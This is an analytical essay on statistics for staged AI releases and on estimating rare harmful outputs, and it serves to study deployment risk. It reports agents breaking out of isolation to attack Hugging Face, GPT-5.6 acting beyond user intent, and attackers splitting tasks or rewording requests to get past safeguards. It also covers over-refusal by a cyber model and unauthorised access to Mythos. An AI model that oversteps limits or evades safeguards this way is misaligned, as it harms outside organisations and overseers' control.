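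Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. They show that a few users can harm many outsiders, but not how often this happens. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 also didn't have to get into a small preview, because Claude Code was on general sale.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

A 2026 case did involve a restricted release. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and made it available only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on the chat service Discord got in the same day through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for a contractor and that the group guessed where the model was hosted with the help of earlier leaks.

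Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April after its source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access and had found no evidence that the group had reached Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic did not confirm the details, but the demonstration makes the basic claim of unauthorised access credible.

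The group reportedly used the model continuously for those two weeks, but not for cyberattacks. If so, the preview appeared free of attacks because the intruders did not intend any, even though its access controls had failed on the first day. A developer that judged the preview only by the absence of attacks would have thought the controls were working.

### What vetted access is for

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) is the most detailed published account of how a developer vets users. It describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity, which customers may use to find flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal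 statements about the intended work. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual account holders to use hardware security keys, which make stolen passwords much less useful and so lower h.

GPT-6 Cyber went first to vetted customers in Daybreak Red, in November 2026, according to NDTV. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported that Google was starting with a smaller group of defenders for Gemini 4 Carbon, with other members of its Fairwind Program to follow. Fairwind is open to selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind has since announced that Carbon "is now available".

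These programmes have several aims, and a period without attacks means something different for each. One aim is to keep attackers out. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises checks to ensure that customers use its models only for defence and research. The developer can judge whether these checks keep attackers out by testing them directly, since a period without attacks could also mean that no attacker has tried to get in or that one is waiting to act.

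OpenAI also aims to give defenders its best models before attackers widely use similar ones. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, according to NDTV. Accounts differ on how many of these flaws have been fixed. NDTV reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes, while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites CyberScoop as saying that all of the flaws had been patched. But a patch protects only people who install it, and Fortune (2026) warned after the Mythos case that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. This aim should be measured by how many systems defenders secure before attackers catch up. That number could be high or low whether or not one of the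 preview's users was malicious.

Developers also want to gather data, and Google said it would use feedback from Carbon's first users to refine the safeguards before the wider release. Vetted defenders are well placed to report when a safeguard blocks legitimate work, but they can't show how a criminal would get round it. OpenAI's experience suggests that such feedback pushes developers to make their models refuse less. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests. It completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced cyber tasks, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

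The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of the same requests. If a malicious user's chance of success, c, rose in proportion to the completion rate, it would be 63 times as high with the cyber model, and vetting would have to cut q by the same factor to keep qc unchanged. The real increase in c is probably much smaller, because attackers can rephrase a request that the general model refuses or split it into parts, as GTG-1002 did when it gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate. But fewer refusals still raise c, and OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk.

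### Do most attempts fail?

A critic might reply that c is tiny because most cyberattacks fail. That is true of single attempts, but the formula needs the chance that a malicious user succeeds at least once during the stage. If each target gives an independent chance a of success, a user who tries t targets succeeds at least once with probability

c = 1 − (1 − a)^t.

If an attacker has a 2% chance of success per target, trying 30 targets gives a 45% chance of at least one success (c). Anthropic reported that GTG-1002 succeeded against "a handful" of its targets. If that means four, the group failed against 87% of its targets and still broke into several important organisations. An agent that can work on many targets at once raises the number of targets (t) with little extra effort from the attacker.

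The objection is stronger for harms that require many difficult steps outside the computer, such as making a biological weapon. A malicious user may get only one or two serious attempts, and the model can't supply equipment or laboratory skill. A low c may then be reasonable, but the developer needs evidence for it from studies of what people can achieve with the model. A preview with no attacks isn't enough, because either a low c or a low q could explain it.

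### Would other tools do as well?

If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, restricting one model prevents little. Releasing the new model increases the expected number of successful attacks by nq(c₁ − c₀), where c₁ is the chance of success with that model and c₀ is the chance with the best alternative. If those chances are 10% and 8%, the new model is responsible for only a fifth of the successful attacks by its malicious users.

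The gap can close quickly. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). GTG-1002 also relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, which Claude operated. The Vanguard USA reported that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models (which anyone can download) with the safeguards removed.

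This is a good reason not to restrict a model that is no better than the alternatives. It is a weaker reason when the model is well ahead, which is when developers tend to use vetted access. Models with similar skill can also give an attacker different amounts of help, because their safeguards differ. GPT-5.5 had safeguards for ordinary users, and OpenAI reserved lower refusal rates for vetted defenders. The comparison also has to include the number of victims, because an attacker who could have broken into two organisations with other tools may reach 17 with a better one, even if c is the same.

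### How good would screening have to be?

The remaining objection is that vetting keeps q close to zero in a preview. This is plausible for a handful of well-known companies, especially if a third party also knows who they are. OpenAI, for example, shared the identities of its GPT-5.6 preview partners with the US government. Identity checks also deter people who don't want a crime traced back to them. They would have hindered GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, both of which told Claude, without having to prove it, that they were doing legitimate security testing.

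Determined attackers can pass identity checks, however. Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. They wanted to earn money for the state, but someone who can deceive an employer this way might end up working for a vetted partner. Screening probably works better against opportunists than against governments, so the few malicious users who get through may be unusually capable, in which case c rises as q falls.

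Claims about screening are also hard to verify. To keep the chance of admitting a malicious user to a cohort of 5,000 below 1%, the developer needs q to be below about 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about 1.5 million vetted users, none of them malicious, even if the developer could recognise every malicious user.

A developer can learn more by testing its own admissions process with fake applicants. If 60 testers apply with convincing false identities and the screeners reject them all, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate for such applicants is 5%. The test requires few resources and harms nobody, and the developer can repeat it whenever the rules change. It covers only the deceptions that the testers think of, and it does not measure the risk from vetted users who later turn malicious or from outsiders who, like the Discord group, never apply.

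## The tradeoff between limiting exposure and detecting harm

Vetting users and keeping the cohort small both make a severe harm less likely during a stage. They also make the stage less informative, because a developer that waits for harms to happen can learn only from those that do. The chance of detecting a harm by seeing it happen can't exceed the chance that it happens:

1 − (1 − sp)^n ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n.

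The right-hand side is the chance that at least one harm occurs in n exposures, and the left-hand side is the chance that somebody notices at least one. They are equal only if monitoring is perfect. Both formulas assume independent exposures, but the inequality would hold without that assumption, since nobody can observe a harm that hasn't occurred.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant fears that a flaw in it could cause a long power cut. The developer keeps the first stage so small that, even if the flaw exists, the chance of a power cut is only 1%. The stage then has at most a 1% chance of revealing the flaw. If the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the flaw existed, completing the stage without detecting it would lower that to 49.7% at best.

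A stage with no detected harm multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by one minus the detection power. Halving the odds therefore requires a detection power of 50%. Because the flaw is detected only if it causes a power cut, the developer must accept at least a 50% chance of a power cut if the flaw exists. Dividing the odds by 20 raises that minimum to 95%. Splitting the release into many small stages doesn't avoid this tradeoff. If the flaw exists and each stage has a 1% chance of a power cut, the chance of at least one power cut over 100 stages is 63%, and the chance of detection is no higher.

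These percentages all assume that the flaw exists. A developer who thinks there is only a 1% chance that it does could run a stage with 95% statistical power while facing less than a 1% chance of a power cut. If the stage were clean, the probability of the flaw would fall from 1% to 0.05%. But the developer would need good grounds for the original 1% before running the stage.

The developer can avoid the tradeoff by reducing the damage from each failure instead of the number of failures. If early users let an agent work only on copies of their files, a wrongly deleted folder reveals the flaw without destroying the original. This is harder to arrange for a model that gives advice, because the developer cannot copy a user's circumstances to test what happens when the user follows the advice.

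### How many harms occur before the release stops

Staging is more useful when the developer can tolerate a few harms. Suppose one conversation in a million leads to a harm, monitoring catches one harm in ten, and the developer withdraws the model after the first harm it notices. If each harm has probability s of being noticed, the number of harms up to and including the first noticed one follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/s, which is ten here. Cohort size doesn't affect this average, though harms accumulate more slowly in a smaller cohort.

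Cohort size matters once somebody has noticed a harm, while the developer investigates and withdraws the model. If the response takes d days and the service handles N conversations a day, another pNd harms occur on average. The expected total is

1/s + pNd.

| Conversations a day | Monitoring sensitivity | Response time | Average wait for the first noticed harm | Expected harms in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
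| 10 million | 10% | 3 days | 1 day | 40 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 days | 100 days | 10.3 |
| 10 million | 50% | 3 days | 5 hours | 32 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 3 days | 20 days | 2.3 |
| 10 million | 10% | 3 hours | 1 day | 11.25 |

If a developer takes three days to respond, cutting traffic by a factor of 100 reduces the expected harms from 40 to about 10.3. Nearly all of the prevented harms would have happened during those three days. A developer who could respond in three hours would get almost the same benefit at full scale, and would learn about the flaw in one day instead of 100. Better monitoring helps most in the small cohort, where it cuts the total by more than three-quarters.

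Ten is only an average, and there is a 5% chance that more than 28 harms occur before anyone notices one. The calculation assumes that the harm rate stays constant, that monitoring has the same chance of catching each harm, that the developer acts on the first genuine report, and that withdrawing the model ends the harm. The last assumption fails if people have downloaded the weights.

In practice, stages also have time limits. A 30-day stage at 100,000 conversations a day would produce three harms on average and have only a 26% chance of revealing one. If the developer then widened access to 10 million conversations a day, the flaw would probably still be there. Averaged over whether or not the stage reveals the flaw, the expected total is about 32 harms, only a fifth below the 40 expected from releasing to everyone at once. To get the full benefit, the developer would have to keep the cohort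 small until it noticed a harm, and so would never widen access to a harmless model.

The formula understates the value of staging when a single event harms many users. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a flaw triggered by a rare emergency, one user in 1,000 asks a question on the day of the emergency that produces dangerous instructions. That harms ten people in a cohort of 10,000 and 1.2 million in the full service. A small cohort greatly limits the damage if the emergency happens during the stage, although it doesn't reveal the flaw any sooner.

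None of this helps much if even one event is intolerable. Even with perfect monitoring and an instant response, 1/s equals one, so the developer stops the release only after the event it wanted to prevent. A smaller cohort delays the event, which helps only if the developer uses the time to find the flaw another way.

### Forecasting harm as access widens

A developer with n clean exposures may want to know the chance of a harm before the total reaches 10n. The answer depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior, averaging (1 − p)^m over the posterior distribution gives the chance that the next m exposures will also be clean:

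(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Reaching a total of 10n exposures takes another 9n. The chance that these 9n are all clean is about 10%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 90%. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that they are all clean is about √(n / (n + m)) with m = 9n, or 32%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 68%.

The table compares these forecasts with two that use prior knowledge. The third row uses the informative prior Beta(1, 90,000) from the earlier comparison of methods, with n = 10,000. The last row assumes that the developer is 90% sure the harm can't occur, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about its rate if it can occur.

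| Prior | Chance of harm before the total reaches 2n | Before it reaches 10n | Total at which the chance reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 90% | 1.05n |
| Jeffreys | 29% | 68% | 1.11n |
| Informative, Beta(1, 90,000) | 9% | 47% | 1.5n |
| 90% sure that no harm is possible | At most 2.6% | At most 7.1% | About 4n |

Under the uniform prior, a developer who accepts a 5% chance of harm in each stage can increase total exposures by only about 5% per stage. Going from 10,000 exposures to 1.2 billion would take about 228 stages. The chance of getting through all of them without harm would be 1 in 120,000, the same as for a single jump, but the developer would have more opportunities to stop after the first harm.

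The 90% and 68% are what someone with almost no other information should expect, not how often real releases go wrong. A developer with good evidence from elsewhere should expect a better outcome, but the figures in the last two rows are lower mainly because of what the developer believed before the stage began.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn such forecasts into a method for deciding how fast to expand a fleet of driverless cars. They ask how much further the cars can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, rather than trying to prove a very low accident rate for the whole life of the fleet. Each safe period extends this distance, which they call the confidence horizon, and so allows more driving.

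In the last row of the table, 10,000 clean exposures and a 5% limit give the assistant a horizon of about 30,000 more exposures. At 10,000 exposures a month, that would last three months. If use doubled every month, the assistant would reach the horizon in about five weeks. Bishop and colleagues point out that a growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner, so a regulator can control the risk by limiting growth.

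In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs about the system and then takes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. The assessor doesn't have to invent a complete prior, but still needs a strong belief to start from. In one example, an assessor who is already 90% confident that driverless cars are 100 times safer than the average US driver needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Those miles only have to raise confidence that the cars are no worse than the average driver from 90% to 95%.

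Aircraft certification works in a similar way, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Airbus A320-series aircraft had flown more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand. A thousand flights can't justify confidence in tens of millions. But regulators first need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the first six months. If those flights are safe, they help justify confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. The initial confidence comes mostly from how engineers designed and checked the software.

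The method is difficult to apply to AI models because it is hard to show that they cannot cause the harm. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small conventional program contains no dangerous fault, but Bishop and colleagues note that machine learning undermines the established methods for checking this. A language model also draws its words at random, so its harm rate will rarely be exactly zero. If the developer is only 50% sure that the harm is impossible, the worst-case chance of harm before the total reaches 10n rises from 7% to 40%.

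The forecasts also assume that the system stays the same. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that if a fatal accident leads to a redesign, the earlier data may become obsolete. AI developers often change a model or its safeguards between stages, even without an accident. Later research, summarised in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), lets an assessor carry over some evidence from before a change if there are grounds to believe the change was an improvement. Developers can wrongly believe that a change is an improvement, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

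### A release rule with a risk budget

Software companies face a milder version of the same problem whenever they test an update on part of their user base. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives a formal rule for how many users to include in each stage of a release. The developer sets a budget, the largest total loss it will accept during the release, and a tolerance, δ, the acceptable probability of exceeding that budget. The rule then makes each stage as large as these limits allow.

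Each stage is an A/B test, and the loss is the difference that the new version makes to the users who get it. The developer never sees how those users would have done with the old version, so it estimates this from the comparison group. Before the next stage, the rule takes these steps:

1. It updates the estimated average outcome under each version, along with the uncertainty in each estimate.
2. It estimates how much of the budget the release has already used.
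3. It forecasts the total loss for any possible size of the next stage.
4. It picks the largest size for which the chance of exceeding the budget is within that stage's share of the tolerance, up to half of the available users.

The tolerances for the stages must satisfy 1 − ∏(1 − Δ_t) ≤ δ, where Δ_t is the tolerance for stage t and δ is the overall tolerance. With an overall tolerance of 5% and ten stages with equal tolerances, each stage gets about 0.51%. The developer can also reserve some of the overall tolerance for later stages, which helps if it expects to improve the update along the way.

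Suppose the developer of the assistant accepts 500 extra failed tasks during a release and gives the next stage a tolerance of 1%. In the first stage, 1,000 users try the new version and 1,000 keep the old one. Assume the number of failed tasks per user has a standard deviation of one and the developer starts with almost no prior information. If both groups average the same number of failures, the rule allows about 3,800 users on the new version in the next stage. If the new version causes 0.03 more failures per user, the rule allows about 2,700. At 0.3 more failures per user, most of the 500 extra failures have already occurred, and the rule allows only about 240 users.

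In simulations with ten stages of 500 users, Li and colleagues found that the rule exceeded its budget in about 1.2% of runs, against a tolerance of 5%. This held for several distributions of outcomes, including one with unusually many extreme values. The rule failed when they made the update's effect worse at every stage, because it forecast each stage from the better results of earlier ones. They also applied the rule to statistics from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, though they had to simulate the individual users' data. LinkedIn's actual schedule roughly matched what the rule would have recommended with part of the budget held back.

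The rule works well for failed tasks, complaints or lost revenue, which are frequent enough to measure after one stage and small enough that the total builds up gradually. It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the developer measures only whether the assistant helps to cause a power cut, and none happens in the first stage. The average loss and the variation between users are both zero. A developer that relied on those two figures would find no risk to its budget and move straight to half of all users. A single power cut could then use up the whole budget.

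Li and colleagues extend the rule to outcomes that don't follow a normal distribution, so a developer could include a small chance of an enormous loss. But data from a clean stage can't supply that chance, so it would have to come from the prior, which would then largely determine the schedule. The rule also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version another user has, but the victim of a cyberattack may use neither version.

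### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 shows why it matters what changes between stages. OpenAI released a larger version at each stage, going from 124 million parameters, or weights, in February 2019 to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It feared that people might use the larger versions to mass-produce misleading text.

A period without misuse of a smaller model was weak evidence that people would not misuse a larger one. The harm rate depends partly on what a model can do, and each larger model could do more. An attacker who had no use for the 124-million-parameter model might still have wanted the largest one. In the forecasting method's terms, OpenAI was changing the system and the number of exposures at the same time.

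Monitoring was limited too. In its 2019 report on the release, OpenAI said it had found people discussing misuse in publicly accessible forums, but no direct misuse. Someone using GPT-2 for propaganda had little reason to announce it there. Because anyone could download the weights, OpenAI couldn't read users' conversations or stop a release once it had begun, so the formula for harms before stopping doesn't apply. In August 2019, two computer science graduates published a reproduction of the largest model, which OpenAI was still withholding.

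GPT-2's capabilities were modest, and the widespread misuse that people feared didn't appear. This is good evidence that releasing it did little harm, but much weaker evidence that the staged release prevented harm or would have revealed a rare harm. The staged release did give outside researchers nine months to study the smaller models and work on ways to detect machine-written text, which had some value even if nobody planned to misuse GPT-2.

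### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI later made repeated release a general principle, which it called iterative deployment. Sam Altman's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that releasing increasingly capable systems one at a time gives people and institutions a chance to adapt and lets developers correct mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. The alternative would be to develop in private for years, then release a far more powerful system to a world with no experience of its predecessors.

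The statistical argument for this is strong where harms are common or recoverable. Testers can't imagine everything that hundreds of millions of people will do, and OpenAI conceded in its announcement of GPT-5.6 that no evaluation can cover every product configuration or real-world workflow. Use quickly reveals common problems that testers missed, as it did within three days for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Delay also leaves people without a useful product and, in cybersecurity, gives defenders less time to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools.

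Critics object that the first users, and sometimes people who never agreed to use the product, suffer the harms from which the developer learns. ChatGPT's users, for example, had not volunteered to test a sycophantic model. Critics also argue that public releases push competitors to move faster, so releases meant to give society time may leave it with less. Once companies have built a model into their work, withdrawing it becomes expensive, which lengthens the response time in the formula above.

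People disagree more deeply about whether smaller warnings would come before a catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* treats progress as continuous, so that developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It contrasts this approach with OpenAI's extra caution over GPT-2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, disagreed with this view of progress in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that the first system able to kill everyone must be safe on the first attempt, because no one would be left to learn from a failure, and lessons from weaker systems may not carry over.

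If Yudkowsky is right about such systems, the detection–occurrence inequality means that iterative deployment can't help prevent that harm, because the only informative event would also end any chance to correct the system. If severe failures usually have milder versions, developers can learn from those, and the inequality is much less of an obstacle. Past releases don't settle which view is right, because they include many mild failures that led to corrections but no catastrophe that could be checked for earlier warning signs.

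Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, criticised the 2025 statement on different grounds. He said that the GPT-2 release was an early example of iterative deployment, and that OpenAI was now setting a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before slowing down. This criticism is sound for rare harms, because if a small release has at most a 1% chance of producing such evidence, the absence of that evidence can't justify going ahead.

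### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026 with a small preview and then a very large final expansion of access. The preview began on 26 June, only with partners in the United States (AFP, *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9*, 2026). Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" and that a public release would follow if all went well (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). On 7 July OpenAI said it was extending the preview worldwide. Two days later it released the models to the public, gradually over about 24 hours (Xinhua, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family*, 2026).

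The restricted preview lasted 11 days and the whole preview 13. Bloomberg's count of 20 partners covered only those using Amazon's Bedrock service, so the total may have been higher. Suppose users ran 20,000 agent tasks a day, or 260,000 over the 13 days. If one task in a million caused severe harm, the preview would have had a 23% chance of producing at least one case. If monitoring caught half of such cases, the chance of detecting at least one would have been 12%.

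If the public then ran 10 million tasks a day, the first full day would bring the total number of tasks to about 39 times the number in the preview. If the preview had produced no severe harms, the chance of one on that day would be 97% under the uniform prior and 84% under the Jeffreys prior. OpenAI had much more evidence than either prior assumes, but little of it could have come from the preview.

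Spreading the launch over 24 hours would have helped only if OpenAI could respond within hours. If traffic rose steadily to 10 million tasks a day, the rollout would include about 5 million tasks and an average of five severe harms. If monitoring caught 10% of severe harms, OpenAI would have a 39% chance of noticing at least one. But if OpenAI took three days to respond, the rollout would already be complete.

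OpenAI ran the preview mainly to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, rather than to observe severe harm. A short preview is well suited to answering the second question. If the safeguards wrongly blocked 1% of tasks, there would be about 2,600 wrongly blocked tasks in 260,000, enough to estimate the rate precisely and usefully compare types of work.

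A preview could also measure some unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in agentic coding tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, sometimes by taking actions nobody had asked for. The absolute rates were low, but programmers who check an agent's work would notice many of these actions, so s could be high. The same programmers would be less likely to reveal how the model responds to a suicidal teenager.

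The evidence about severe misuse came mainly from deliberate tests. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past the safeguards across many prompts or contexts. Human testing continued during the preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, ran additional tests on the models, and the administration allowed the wider release after these tests and further meetings, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, which cites Axios.

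These tests can find a dangerous capability without an attack on a real victim, so they avoid the detection–occurrence inequality. But they were hard for outsiders to judge. Just before the public launch, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that independent review was limited and that many of the most enthusiastic opinions came from OpenAI employees.

OpenAI objected to the government's role in deciding who got access, saying that this should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The argument has some force, because if a preview has only a 12% chance of revealing a severe harm, extending it by two weeks adds little information and delays the benefits for everyone else. But the delay also gave the government time to run its own tests, which could find problems that the preview would probably have missed.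 A reasonable preview would last as long as such tests need, regardless of how long the developer has gone without reports of harm from a few partners.

### Agents that cause harm before any release

Limiting who can use a model does not prevent harm that it causes while the developer is testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Restricting a new model to 20 partners, or to none, would not make such an incident less likely.

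The exposures in this case are the tasks that agents run during training and evaluation. If one such task in a million leads to an attack on an outside organisation, a developer that runs a million of them has a 63% chance of causing at least one attack before any customer gets access. A count of exposures that starts on release day omits these tasks. Internal tests may also be more dangerous per task than ordinary use, since testers may switch off safeguards or instruct agents to find and exploit flaws.

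The developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the agents can reach. Bloomberg (2026) reported that after a series of incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology accessed outside platforms, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. If the isolation works, an agent that tries to break out does no harm to outsiders, and the developer can still record the attempt. The developer can then run many more tasks to learn how often agents try, with far less risk than waiting for an attack on a real company. But it can't assume the isolation will work, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident were also supposed to be isolated.

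## Estimating rare harmful outputs by sampling the model

A developer can estimate a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful response, by sending it to a language model many times from the same starting state and counting the harmful responses. If 20 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the probability is about 1 in 500, and a developer who sampled only one response would have had a 99.8% chance of seeing a safe one. Doctors can't measure a patient's chance of reacting to a drug this way, because they can't return the patient to the moment before the dose and repeat it. They learn only whether the patient reacted, not whether the reaction had a 1% or a 90% chance of happening.

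These responses stay in the laboratory, so the developer can collect many of them without harming anyone. However, sampling one prompt repeatedly only shows how often that prompt produces a harmful response. If every prompt does so one time in a million, sampling an ordinary prompt three million times has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful response. If all the harmful responses come from one prompt in a million, the same sampling would almost never produce any. The developer therefore needs to test many prompts and measure a very small probability for each.

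### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst of 100,000 prompts will be from a test of 1,000 in which nothing has gone wrong. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, θ, of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln θ), which is higher for more dangerous prompts and spreads out the very small probabilities.
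3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to prompts rarer than any in the test.

The straight line is an approximation that holds for the extreme values of many distributions, namely those whose tails resemble that of the Gumbel distribution. The worst of n prompts typically has a score that only one prompt in n reaches, so S = 1/n and

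ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln θ_n = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a).

Since a is negative, −ln θ_n shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10^9 among 100 prompts and 1 in 10^6 among 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 9 to 6, so the forecast is 1 in 10^4 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10^2.67, or about 1 in 460, for 100,000. A developer who sampled each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

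If the target is one fixed sentence, researchers can measure a probability of one in a billion without sampling billions of responses. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Jones and colleagues used this shortcut for most of their results. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results for larger sets, which in most tests contained 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They made the forecasts by fitting a line to the ten highest scores and, for comparison, by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

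| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts that fail routinely | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

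The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler fit. Before a release, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make the model look safer than it is.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 or 500 times per request and checked each response for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability after release to forecast how much longer the model can be used at low risk. During a staged release, this could warn a developer before the first failure.

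The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Data from a beta test can help meet this assumption, but attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Even if they don't, the ten highest scores can miss a separate type of failure. If one prompt in a million uses an odd format that always defeats the safeguards, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including one, so the fitted line will almost certainly not reflect it. Jones and colleagues believe that forecasts for billions of prompts need only slightly more extrapolation. That is optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and their experiments spanned at most three.

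### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured harmful responses more directly. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without trying to bypass the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

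The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't mean that the model usually complies. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. Someone who makes that request once will almost certainly get a safe answer, but an attacker who repeats it about 6,900 times has an even chance of getting a harmful one. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

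Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated elicitation probability for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use unless the developer also tests other wordings.

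They then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst results among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so nearly every original request probably had rewordings in both parts. The test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings but provides little evidence about new subjects.

### Importance sampling

Sampling every prompt 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, and it still misses most failures rarer than 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the compute needed. They draw responses from a modified version of the model, called the sampler, that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct the estimate for the change.

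Let f(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, g(x) the probability that the sampler does, and h(x) a label that is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for others. The elicitation probability is

Σ f(x)h(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the sampler's responses, with each harmful one weighted by f(x)/g(x). The developer can estimate it by drawing k responses from the sampler, adding up the weights of the harmful ones and dividing by k. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if the sampler can produce every harmful response that the original model can.

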